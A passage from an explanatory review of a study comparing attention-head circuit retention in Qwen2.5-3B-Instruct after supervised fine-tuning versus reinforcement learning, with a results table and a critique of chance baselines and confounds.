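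Comparing internal features gives more direct evidence. The crosscoder study of supervised training on reasoning traces found that old features took on new uses. But supervised training on traces imitates written solutions, while reinforcement learning starts from the model's own answers, so it might use the model's features differently.

### Circuits after reinforcement learning

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) compared circuits after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter chat model, to answer science questions. Then they trained the resulting model further with a variant of GRPO that used right-or-wrong rewards, groups of 64 answers and no penalty for diverging from the original model.

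To find the circuits, they used pairs of chemistry questions that differed in one respect, such as which molecule the question named. For each attention head, they learned a number $m$ between 0 and 1 that blended its activations on the two questions:

$$\tilde a = (1-m)\,a_{\text{original}} + m\,a_{\text{changed}}$$

Training pushed the model toward the answer to the changed question while replacing as few activations as possible. The heads whose activations still had to be replaced formed the circuit. The researchers repeated this search in each model and counted how many heads from the original model's circuit remained.

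| Model | Heads in circuit | Share of all heads | Original circuit heads retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 297 | 51.6% | 100% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | about 265 | 46.0% | about 52% |
| After reinforcement learning | about 296 | 51.4% | about 68% |

The gap was similar in the runs that scored highest on the science questions. After one pass through the data, the model had kept 63.5 percent of its original heads with supervised fine-tuning and 69.8 percent with reinforcement learning. After the second pass, the figures were 59.0 and 72.5 percent. The two methods preserved similar amounts when the model had learned little of the new task, and the gap grew as its scores rose. The model learned the task faster with supervised fine-tuning, but its scores on tests of other abilities fell more.

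Here, reinforcement learning preserved more of the circuit than supervised fine-tuning did, even though it moved the model's outputs further from the original's. This doesn't fit the usual explanation for why reinforcement learning causes milder forgetting, which is that it keeps outputs closer to the original's. The result is a reason not to judge internal change from outputs alone.

The retention figures are much less impressive when compared with chance. A random selection of 46.0 percent of all heads would include, on average, the same share of the original circuit, so the supervised model's 52 percent is only about 6 points above chance. For reinforcement learning, 68 percent is about 17 points above chance. Either both kinds of training changed the circuit a great deal, or the search returns different heads each time for other reasons. Rojas Nunez and colleagues do not report how much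 two searches in the same model overlap, which would help distinguish these explanations.

The paper interprets the rise from 69.8 to 72.5 percent as a sign that reinforcement learning can restore disrupted parts of a circuit. But the original circuit has 297 heads, so the rise amounts to only about eight, which could easily come from variation in the search. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the model trained with it had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. A fairer test would start from the same model and compare reinforcement learning with extra supervised training of the same length.

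The experiment covered one model, one subject and attention heads only, as the researchers acknowledge. It also examined circuits for answering chemistry questions but tested forgetting on other tasks, such as common sense, following instructions and writing code. A model could keep its chemistry circuit and lose its ability to code, or the reverse. To connect forgetting to changes in circuits, researchers would have to find the circuits for the forgotten abilities in the original model and check whether they still work after each kind of training.
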